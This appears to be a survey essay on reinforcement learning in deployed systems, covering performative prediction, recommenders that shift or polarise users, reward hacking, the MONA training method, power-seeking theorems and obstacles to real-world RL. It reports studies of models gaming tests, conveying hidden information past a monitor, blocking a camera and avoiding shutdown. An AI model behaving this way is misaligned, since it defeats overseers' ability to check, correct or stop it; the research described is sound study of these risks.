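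Later work extended these results. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes versions with several decision-makers who retrain at the same time, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related results for language models. The 2026 paper's list of early special cases of performative prediction includes research on algorithmic fairness, such as the lending study by Liu and colleagues.

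### Reinforcement learning run by people

Repeated retraining can be a form of RL. Gilbert and colleagues treat the population as the state, the new model as the action, the rule for retraining as the policy, and the model's accuracy on the new population as the reward. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be written as an RL problem, and that RL can be treated as performative prediction because the policy affects which situations the system encounters.

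Even after the translation, the two differ in practice. In the basic performative model, the population responds fully within one step, so there is little reason to plan over a long period. The model's reward is accuracy, whereas the lender's RL system is rewarded for profit.

People who use a scoring model can do the trial and error themselves, however. Gilbert and colleagues describe companies' strategic use of machine learning as "human-driven RL". A lender's analysts might change the cut-off, test a new letter, compare the profits and keep whatever works. After five years, they could arrive at the same badly timed reminders as an RL system, even though the only program they used was a scoring model.

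Human involvement still makes a difference, because staff can test far fewer combinations than an automated system and may object to a letter that exploits customers. Gilbert and colleagues note that when designers decide how to turn predictions into actions, their oversight can reduce reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. This protection depends on what the staff are trying to achieve, and they may not object if their bonuses depend on late fees.

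Another intermediate case is the contextual bandit, a program that companies often use for targeted advertising. It observes information about a person, chooses an action, receives a reward and learns which actions work best. It acts and explores as an RL system does, and many practitioners count it as RL. But its training treats the next person or visit as unaffected by the last action. A lender's bandit could learn which loan offer people are most likely to accept, but it would not learn to make an offer that loses money today but might lead to profitable business with the customer next year.

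### Which differences are of kind, and what carries over

The intermediate cases suggest that these systems differ mostly in degree from earlier automated decision-making. Scoring programs also learn without detailed instructions, sometimes act without human approval, change the people they score, and cause harm through badly chosen goals. RL systems that act alone over long periods can do all of this to a greater extent, and the combination makes them harder to oversee.

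One difference in kind is that training gives the five-year system credit for how its actions change later situations. A scoring model gets no such credit, even if its developers retrain it every week, because each round of training rewards it only for fitting the latest data. Even so, a lender that uses a scoring model may affect its customers in much the same way as one that uses the five-year system, if its staff adjust everything around the model to increase long-term profit.

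The other difference in kind is that these systems choose actions, while the earlier ones made predictions. A prediction that a loan applicant will repay is either right or wrong, even though the lender may never learn which for the applicants it rejects. Actions have no direct equivalent of an error rate, because a reminder sent to a borrower can only be better or worse than the alternatives, and judging it requires estimating what would have happened if the lender had sent a different one.

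This may also help explain why ADM research had paid little attention to such systems. The standard methods required a decision, a score and a later outcome, and companies rarely gave researchers the access that Obermeyer and colleagues had. Those obstacles would have made an RL recommender difficult to study even on a platform with billions of users. Chan and colleagues said the systems had received little attention simply because they were not yet in widespread public use. Limited deployment may have contributed, but it was probably not the whole reason.

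Much of the earlier work is still useful. The hospital study shows why it is useful to check a convenient target against a direct measure of what people care about. For the lender, this could mean comparing the system's profits with customers' debts and defaults for each group over the full five years. Gilbert and colleagues' concern with specification gives more reason for such checks, because a system that acts on a bad target can do more damage than one that only ranks people by it.

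Research on delayed impact also offers a way to build such concerns into training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method for making a classifier as accurate as possible while keeping measures of its later effects within limits. A lender could similarly maximise profit on the condition that no group's average credit score falls. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lender instead raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible while limiting the loss of profit. Both approaches need good evidence about later effects, and for a five-year system some of that evidence would take five years to collect.

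Equal opportunity is much harder to apply to the five-year system. It requires the lender to treat equally all applicants who would repay, which makes sense if the likelihood of repayment is a fact about the applicant. The system's offers, messages and collection methods can change that likelihood, so there may be no fixed group of people who would repay.

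## What does a long horizon change?

The lender's five-year system is rewarded for changing its customers if the change increases total reward within the five years. Many RL systems have no fixed period and are instead trained to maximize the discounted return, Σ γᵗrₜ, where γ is the discount factor and rₜ is the reward t steps from now.

### The effective horizon

If every reward is 1, the discounted return is 1/(1 − γ). This number is called the effective horizon because discounting by γ gives rewards the same total weight as counting that many steps in full and ignoring the rest. It is 1 step when γ is 0, 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

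Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ at 0.9, the effective horizon is ten steps, but about 35% of the total weight falls on later rewards. The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in time depends on how often the system acts. The hotel cooling program that Ali and colleagues describe, with γ at 0.98 and a step every five minutes, has an effective horizon of 50 steps, or just over four hours. A recommender with the same γ that acts once a day would have an effective horizon of 50 days.

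Suppose a recommender shows a person one item a day and can choose between A and B. A is worth 1 every day. B is worth nothing on the first day, but the person forms a habit that makes it worth 1.5 on every later day. With a discount factor of γ, always showing A earns 1/(1 − γ), and always showing B earns 1.5γ/(1 − γ). B is therefore better when 1.5γ > 1, or γ > 2/3.

| γ | Effective horizon | Return from A | Return from B | Better choice |
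|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 1 | 0 | A |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 10 | 13.5 | B |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 100 | 148.5 | B |

The designers decided only what counts as engagement and how far ahead to count it, and nobody asked for the habit. The recommender can learn to show B without any concept of a habit, because showing B led to higher totals during training.

A longer horizon also makes smaller changes in people worth causing. If the habit is worth h a day, B is the better choice when h is greater than 1/γ, which is about 1.11 when γ is 0.9 and about 1.01 when γ is 0.99. In practice, a recommender might never detect such a small gain amid the ordinary variation in people's behaviour.

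The calculation is the same if B is a language lesson that becomes enjoyable with practice. A system with a long horizon can accept less reward now to change people in ways that bring it more reward later. If the reward is based on engagement, it does not depend on whether the change helps or harms them.

### Incentives to change users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns reward when the user clicks. The five simulated users had different tastes, and the most left-wing initially had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. The researchers also built in a polarising effect, so that seeing items from the other side made partisan users more likely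 to click on their own side's items later.

The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing items, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing items, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing items, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it largely showed items that matched the user's existing tastes.

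Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations could not change people's preferences.

The manipulation earned rewards similar to those of a simple rule that recommended at random for the first ten rounds, then stuck to the source with the most clicks. Yet the recommender learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

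*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted recommenders with long-horizon ones. Simulated users with certain tastes were more predictable, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The researchers scored the items that users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained versions that were rewarded for all three scores. These are labelled "penalised" in the table because changing users' tastes now lowered part of their reward.

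| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items it recommended had almost no value when judged by users' original tastes. Once the reward accounted for those tastes, the long-horizon recommender satisfied them best. This suggests that a long horizon amplifies whatever the reward measures, including things designers want.

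The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but many companies would be reluctant to accept. The method also depends on predicting how people's tastes will change. When the researchers replaced the simulated users' true tastes with estimates from a model trained on past choices, the penalised recommender still ranked higher, but the unpenalised one scored better than it did with the true tastes.

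A short horizon reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that some training methods produce far-sighted behaviour even when γ is 0. They tested this with a game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A program that counts only the current reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners with γ at 0 almost never did.

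The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have higher scores at the time of selection, so selection favoured cooperation even though each learner's own training did not. Q-learning, another common method, sometimes produced this unwanted cooperation without any selection. In three of five runs with γ at 0, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it can wrongly credit the current action with the payoff from the last one.

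Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender whose only task was to predict clicks. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news recommender.

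A company could cause the same effect manually. If it trains short-sighted recommenders but each quarter keeps the version that retained the most users, its selection process has a three-month horizon, whatever the value of γ.

All three studies are simulations, and in each the researchers built in the assumption that recommendations change people. Some evidence from real users supports that assumption. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarising effect on work by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. But such evidence does not show that a deployed recommender has learned to exploit the effect. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice.

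Reports that YouTube or Facebook radicalised people do not establish that a long horizon changes people's interests, because such sites still relied largely on machine learning without RL in 2022, according to Gilbert and colleagues. A better test would be to randomly assign people on one platform to recommenders with short or long horizons, then compare how their interests change.

### Reward hacking

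A recommender that polarises people to get more clicks is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a well-known case in which they trained an RL program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon instead of finishing the race, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

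Anyone watching the boat could see the problem, and the designers could have fixed it by changing the reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases that nobody notices. It distinguishes single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action, such as flattering a user, earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two actions together. Multi-step hacks can be harder to detect because each action may look harmless, and an early action can interfere with how people evaluate later ones.

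### Shortening the horizon

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it is a training method designed to prevent multi-step hacks. It replaces the later rewards in the discounted return with an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be:

- Ordinary RL maximises rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …
- MONA maximises rₜ + aₜ, where aₜ is the overseer's approval of the current action.

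The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer recognizes the value of each step. The system gains nothing in training from an action that secretly prepares for a later hack. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another AI model.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments, using the same rewards. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as a set of tests with the same answer, which could be passed with trivial code. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower reward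 but wrote better code. The experiment was somewhat artificial because the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

In another environment, the model assessed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten version, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, which the monitor rarely flagged. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant, whom it should reject. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions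 depended on them. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before the training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a monitor's penalties train a model to hide information, but it shows that a monitor can miss information that affects a decision.

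The last environment was a simple grid in which a program earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the session when it detected a box going in. Programs with longer horizons learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for a second point. With MONA, the program pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the program needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they could still find a horizon long enough for the task and short enough to avoid the hack.

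The approval must be a prediction. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each rewritten loan application, the model again learned to convey nationality through tone.

MONA's main drawback is that the system will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a mistake to top players, who later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They prove that MONA can match or improve on an expert if the overseer's approval accurately reflects how well that expert would do after each action. Ordinary RL will still typically earn more reward. They do not recommend MONA for current systems because they think better monitoring is enough for those systems.

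MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Larger steps leave more room for such hacks. If developers train several models with MONA but keep the one with the best long-term results, they may restore some of the incentives they wanted to remove, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

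### Do far-sighted agents seek power?

Some researchers worry more generally that a far-sighted agent might seek money, resources and continued operation whatever its goal, because these are useful for many purposes. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, measured by how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible reward functions.

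Suppose an agent can either switch off permanently or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, where it can stay forever. Each of these five states has a random reward between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, the agent compares only the rewards for being off and being in the corridor, so each choice is best half the time. As γ approaches 1, the corridor's reward hardly matters, and the agent should choose whichever of the four permanent states has the highest reward. Three of those four are rooms, so avoiding shutdown is best for 75% of the reward functions. The corridor also gives the agent more power, because the best of three random rewards averages 3/4, while the single reward for being off averages 1/2.

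The proof works by rearranging rewards. For any reward function that makes switching off the best choice, swapping the reward of the "off" state with that of one of the rooms produces a reward function that makes staying on the best choice. Staying on must therefore be best for at least as many of the possible arrangements as switching off is.

Turner and colleagues proved that this holds for any γ when an environment has strict symmetries. Their more widely applicable result covers agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to γ approaching 1. In many environments where shutdown is permanent, avoiding shutdown is optimal for such an agent under most reward functions.

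The result assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can fully observe its current state, and an optimal policy. "Most" means most ways of rearranging the rewards, but designers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they suspect it may be difficult to choose a reward that avoids the problem. They also give an example in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the extra options lie on a detour.

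The main objection is that a trained system may not be optimal for the reward used in training, or for any other reward that would help predict its behaviour. Every policy is optimal for a reward function that gives all states the same reward, but such a function doesn't help predict what a system will do. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, which can produce a collection of habits that work well in familiar situations. Turner and colleagues themselves say that learned policies are rarely optimal and that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise applies the prediction to learned policies only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on.

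*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) partly answers the objection by replacing optimality with a weaker condition. The decision-maker only needs to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. If more of those outcomes require power, most settings lead the decision-maker to seek it. The theorem covers many imperfect decision-makers, but it counts possible settings without establishing which ones training is likely to produce. Applying it to a particular AI system would require evidence about how that system's training works.

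### Horizons and motives

A long planning horizon is a reason to expect behaviour that nobody requested, but a system may not learn it. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which two AI bidders could have earned more over several rounds by coordinating to keep prices low. During training with ordinary RL, the bidders tried several ways of coordinating, including using their opening bids as signals, but never settled on one.

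Far-sighted behaviour also doesn't show that a system wants a distant outcome. The recommender that polarised its users had only learned which recommendations led to more clicks in total. Similarly, an agent might avoid shutdown because doing so earned more reward in training, without fearing it.

A short horizon does not rule out long-term aims either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if developers give a language model a "character", it may pursue reward hacks that its RL training did not encourage. The horizon used in training is therefore only one piece of evidence about what a system will do. The kind of test that Kenton and colleagues propose can provide another. If a recommender is retrained in a simulation where right-wing items cannot polarise anyone, and it still shows them to left-wing users, it must be showing them for some reason other than polarisation.

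## Why were such systems not in wide use by 2023?

Companies were using RL in products and industrial plants well before 2023. Besides recommenders, Chan and colleagues themselves list Google's cooling systems and Amazon's supply chains. So whether the systems they described had "not yet seen widespread public deployment" depends on how strictly one applies the four conditions: training by RL, an open-ended environment, a long planning horizon and no human intervention.

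### What companies were already using

Google removed people from the control of its data-centre cooling in stages. In 2016 DeepMind announced that its machine-learning system had cut the cooling bill by 40%. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this system only made recommendations, and managers decided whether to carry them out. The operators found this took too much effort and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand.

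Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the version that replaced it. This version worked in a five-minute loop, like the later commercial program, but it read thousands of sensors, and a local system at the data centre checked each action before carrying it out. At launch, efficiency was 12% better than the historical level. Nine months later it was about 30% better, as the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The engineers deliberately limited the program to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety, and operators could take back control at any time. Gamble and Gao do not call the method RL, but Luo and colleagues say the core algorithm of their own RL program is similar to it.

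The later commercial trials by Luo and colleagues involved very little foresight, because the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Hand-written rules determined how many chillers to run, because the chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, the model would have had to predict whether the remaining chillers could cope for that long.

YouTube had a recommender based on REINFORCE, an RL algorithm that makes an action more likely when high rewards follow it. The recommender learned from records of what earlier versions had shown, and those records favour whatever the earlier versions showed most. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a simulation of this problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system mostly showed the least valuable ones. A program that ignored this bias settled on items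 of middling value, while one that corrected for it found the best item. In a live test, the YouTube recommender increased viewing time by 0.85%, a large amount on a site with around a billion users.

Other parts of YouTube still focused on the short term. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), YouTube's ranker, which orders a few hundred candidate videos, scored them by predicted immediate engagement. The researchers tested a replacement that maximised engagement over several days on the live site. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) reports that YouTube eventually launched an RL ranking system on the page where people watch videos, then on its home page and Shorts.

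Facebook used RL to decide which notifications to send to people's phones. The reward reflected people's activity on Facebook and the number of notifications sent, according to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019). Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) explain in *Horizon* that engineers first trained such policies on records from the existing system, then released them to a fraction of users and retrained them every day on the results of the policies' own decisions. In a live test, the notification policy at first performed about as well as the old system and soon outperformed it.

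Loon, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons steered by rising or sinking into winds that blew in a useful direction. *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron, 2021) reports that Loon replaced its existing controller with an RL program that was better at keeping balloons near their base stations. Alphabet closed Loon in 2021.

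Driverless cars are the hardest case to classify. By 2023 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in parts of Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, on public roads where engineers could not list every situation in advance. But the passenger sets the goal by choosing a destination, most driving decisions concern the next few seconds, and nothing after the trip counts toward the goal. The training also differs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025) reports that deep RL (RL with neural networks) for city driving was still limited to simulation or tightly confined conditions. Driverless cars therefore met the conditions on openness and human intervention better than any RL product did, but probably failed the other two.

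| System | Trained by RL | Open-ended environment | Long planning horizon | No human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data-centre cooling | Probably | No | Not published | Yes, though operators could take over |
| Commercial cooling trials | Yes | No | No: 15 minutes | Yes, during the trials |
| YouTube's REINFORCE recommender | Yes | Partly: limited choices, unpredictable people | Partly: later viewing counts | Yes |
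| Facebook notifications | Yes | Partly: limited choices, unpredictable people | Partly: later activity counts | Yes |
| Loon balloons | Yes | No: changeable winds, but one narrow task | Partly: today's altitude affects later drift | Yes, for steering |
| Driverless cars | Mostly no | Yes | No | Yes: no driver on board |

Several of these entries are judgements, especially the "partly" ones. Chan and colleagues' claim that such systems were not in wide use is correct only if a system had to meet all four conditions fully. YouTube and Facebook had already applied RL systems that partly met them to products with a billion or more users each. A more accurate claim would have been that companies used RL widely for frequent, narrow decisions, such as which video to show next, but not for open-ended work.

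### The nine challenges

In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester tried to explain why RL had spread so slowly outside games and simulations. They listed nine challenges, several of which have a common cause.

The most basic cause is that most real systems have no accurate simulator. A program that learns a game can practise on thousands of copies at once, faster than real time, and lose without consequences. One that controls a real system has to learn from limited experience, often from records that another controller produced. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, each building produced only about 300 records a day, and the managers expected the program to match the existing rules within a few weeks.

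A program with many possible actions needs more experience, which is already scarce, because it has to try enough of the actions to learn which are good. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that a program can learn to choose among millions of related actions more easily than among a couple of hundred unrelated ones.

Robotics provides some evidence that simulators matter. Tang and colleagues found that RL had progressed furthest in skills such as walking, where the physics is relatively stable and easy to simulate. Companies including Boston Dynamics have built RL into four-legged robots. There are far fewer successful examples of robots that learned by RL to work with people, whose behaviour is much harder to simulate.

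Without a simulator, the program also has to explore on the physical system. This can damage the system or its surroundings, so the program has to respect safety limits from the start. Records of past operation rarely include violations of these limits, because the previous controller was supposed to avoid them. The limits can also be difficult to write down. Luo and colleagues had to work with 83 limits, which the facility managers had never needed to express so precisely. Sometimes the limits contradicted one another and left the program with no permitted action.

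An unnecessary notification does much less harm than an overheated building. This may be one reason RL reached billions of social media users before it reached many industrial plants.

Rewards were also hard to specify. Owners often don't know exactly what they want, and when a program improves one measure, they discover others they care about. Averages can hide failures too. A recommender may serve most people well but some badly, and a factory needs every robot to work. Horizon, Facebook's RL software, let engineers change how much each measure counted without rebuilding the training data. This made it easier to experiment with rewards, but someone still had to decide which result was best. Cooling was an unusually good candidate for RL because energy use is easy to measure and almost everyone wants to reduce it.

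Programs that run real systems also cannot observe everything that affects their results. A recommender cannot observe what a user is thinking, and a cooling program may not be able to measure the dirt building up in a pipe. The same action can therefore have different effects on different days. In the commercial trials, temperature sensors drifted out of calibration, and chillers gradually lost efficiency until someone cleaned them. These changes made old data less useful and made it harder to tell whether a new version of the program was better.

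Timing causes two further problems. The consequences of an action may arrive long after it, as when a recommender has to wait weeks to learn whether someone valued a suggestion. The system may also have to make its next decision within milliseconds. The cooling program had about a minute to choose among its 100,000 candidate actions.

The last challenge is explaining what a controller does. People who run a plant want to know the purpose of its actions, particularly unexpected ones, and they need to trace the cause when it fails. At Google, the program learned to produce unusually cold water in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. One operator called this "amazing", but someone who could not see why it worked might reasonably have switched the program off.

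### What happened when researchers combined the challenges

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues tested eight of the nine challenges in simulation, all except explanation. They trained two leading RL algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, on four tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk.

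Some challenges did little harm on their own. Adding meaningless sensor readings slowed learning but barely affected the final result on three of the tasks. Except on the humanoid task, both algorithms also tolerated long delays in the reward, because they could still link a late reward to the action that earned it. Delays in observations or actions did more damage. Learning from fixed records was harder still. D4PG failed on every task when it had only a mediocre controller's records, and an algorithm designed for such records did reasonably well on only two of the four tasks.

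The researchers then combined most of the challenges, except safety limits and competing goals. In the easy version, observations and actions were three steps late, rewards were ten steps late, and each sensor had a 1% chance of sticking briefly. The algorithms had performed close to their best when they faced only one of these problems. The table gives D4PG's average scores, out of a maximum of 1,000.

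| Combined challenges | Pole on a cart | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

DMPO did no better, and even the easy version reduced its humanoid score from 788 to 1. Problems that an algorithm could handle one at a time were very damaging in combination, and real systems usually have several at once.

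The researchers had not adapted either algorithm to these problems, so the scores are a poor guide to what a determined engineering team could achieve. They are better evidence of how much work adapting the algorithms would take. Luo and colleagues likewise found that no standard RL algorithm worked without major changes, and they spent a lot of time with cooling experts. They wrote that for wider use, deploying the system at each new site would have to take less work. Until then, every building was a separate engineering project, and a saving of around 10% would not always cover the cost.

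### The conditions under which deep RL worked

Whittlestone and colleagues approached the same problem from the other direction and listed four conditions under which deep RL worked best:

- The environment is well defined, so that designers can specify what the program observes and what it can do.
- The reward is clear, gives enough information to learn from and is hard to game.
- The program can get plenty of data by interacting with the environment quickly and easily.
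- The developers have a lot of computing power.

Real problems rarely meet all four conditions, and Whittlestone and colleagues thought this was preventing widespread deployment. Video games usually meet them. OpenAI reported in 2019 that OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game in ten months. A program that could learn only from one real building would need about 45,000 years to get that much experience.

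The first condition is nearly the opposite of an open-ended environment. So the systems Chan and colleagues had in mind were rare partly because they required RL to work in the kind of environment where it was weakest.

The successful deployments avoided some of these difficulties. Garau-Luis and colleagues point out that Facebook could collect huge amounts of data from its users, and that a balloon does not change the winds it travels in, so its program has fewer interactions to learn. They found far more prototypes than deployments in the research literature. Researchers tended to tailor a program to a few chosen scenarios, whereas an operator needs a program that can handle everything the service might encounter. For example, a self-driving car has to cope with all kinds of roads and traffic, far more situations than a robot hand faces when solving a Rubik's Cube.

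### Why longer tasks are harder

Suppose a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, any mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. It then completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. If it is 99% reliable per step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. To complete that task 90% of the time, it needs to be about 99.9% reliable per step.

Many real tasks allow a system to recover from mistakes. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. In other tasks, an early mistake makes later ones more likely, which lowers the chance of success.

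Length also makes it harder to test a system before using it. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from records that an old policy produced, so that engineers can reject a bad policy before it affects anyone. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives each recorded sequence of actions a weight:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(aₙ|sₙ) / b(aₙ|sₙ)]

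Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that the old policy would choose it. Sequences that the new policy would produce more often than the old one would therefore count for more. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses such products to train a recommender from old records.

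Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy chooses the first about 66% of the time. The ratio of the new probability to the old is about 1.32 for the first action and 0.68 for the second. Under the old policy, this ratio has a mean of 1 and a mean square of about 1.1. If the steps are independent, the mean square of the weight for a whole sequence of n steps is 1.1ⁿ. After 100 steps it is nearly 13,800, although the mean is still 1. A typical sequence of that length has a weight of around 0.005, and a few sequences with enormous weights largely determine the estimate.

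A rough measure of the loss is the number of recorded sequences divided by the mean square. This is about how many sequences from the new policy would be as informative as the recorded ones.

| Steps | Success at 99% reliability per step | Mean square of the weight | Value of a million recorded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.1 | 909,000 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.6 | 386,000 |
| 50 | 61% | 117 | 8,500 |
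| 100 | 37% | 13,800 | 73 |

Engineers can limit the largest weights or ignore some of the ratios, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. Gauci and colleagues ran several estimation methods side by side and then tried new policies on a small share of users. A live trial is reasonable for notifications but much less so for drug treatment or a power station. Where live trials are too risky, developers have good reason to keep the horizon short or stay close to the old policy.

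### AutoGPT and the early language-model agents

By the spring of 2023, developers had started to build agents from language models, which had learned about many kinds of task from text. OpenAI offered plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to a web browser and to services such as Gmail. The start-up Adept was developing ACT-1, which it said could carry out a task on a computer, such as finding and buying an item online, from a single typed command.

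AutoGPT, released in March 2023, could make any number of calls to GPT-4 to pursue a goal, using the results of earlier calls to decide what to do next. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could run it, so an open-ended agent that could work without supervision was already available to the public when Chan and colleagues published their paper. Of the four conditions, AutoGPT mainly lacked RL training.

Such agents were available but unreliable. Chan and colleagues cited research showing that language models could be poor at planning and reasoning and sometimes made things up. METR later estimated that GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes. Calling the model more often does not solve this problem unless the model can also recognise and correct its earlier mistakes, because each call is another chance to make one.

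AutoGPT's release suggests that unreliability is a weaker barrier for software than for industrial equipment. A developer could publish an agent that often failed, and users could try it without losing much. The manager of a cooling plant would not have accepted an agent that failed that often.

### Why Chan and colleagues expected the barriers to fall

Chan and colleagues acknowledged these limitations but expected developers to overcome them or ignore them "in the pressure to deploy". They expected this pressure to take several forms.

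Profit was one reason to build more agentic systems. They need less human labour, and they may find better solutions because nobody has told them how to do the task. For example, the operators of Google's cooling system wanted to stop carrying out its recommendations by hand, and the program found strategies that surprised them. But commercial pressure did not lead Google to ignore the risks, since it accepted smaller savings to keep the program within safe limits.

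Military rivalry may also lead a country to deploy agentic systems before they are safe, if it fears that its opponents will use such systems to act faster. Chan and colleagues compared this to earlier races over nuclear weapons and missiles. They wrote that prestige can also motivate individual researchers, companies and governments. They quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", even though he believed that governments would use AI to terrorise people.

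Regulation did little to limit agentic systems. The draft EU and UK rules of the time focused on how people used AI, and Chan and colleagues concluded that the development of agentic systems was effectively unregulated. They added that agency might emerge from general improvements even if nobody set out to build it. For example, researchers found that language models reasoned much better when prompted to think step by step.

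Chan and colleagues argued only that larger models, with more data and computing power, would probably be noticeably more agentic even without a major breakthrough. They did not claim that systems far more agentic than those already in development would arrive soon, and they accepted that researchers had been too optimistic about AI before. They considered whether failures would discourage companies from deploying such systems. They hoped for restrictions, but thought that hype and heavy investment would be stronger, since companies had repeatedly deployed AI systems that did not work properly.

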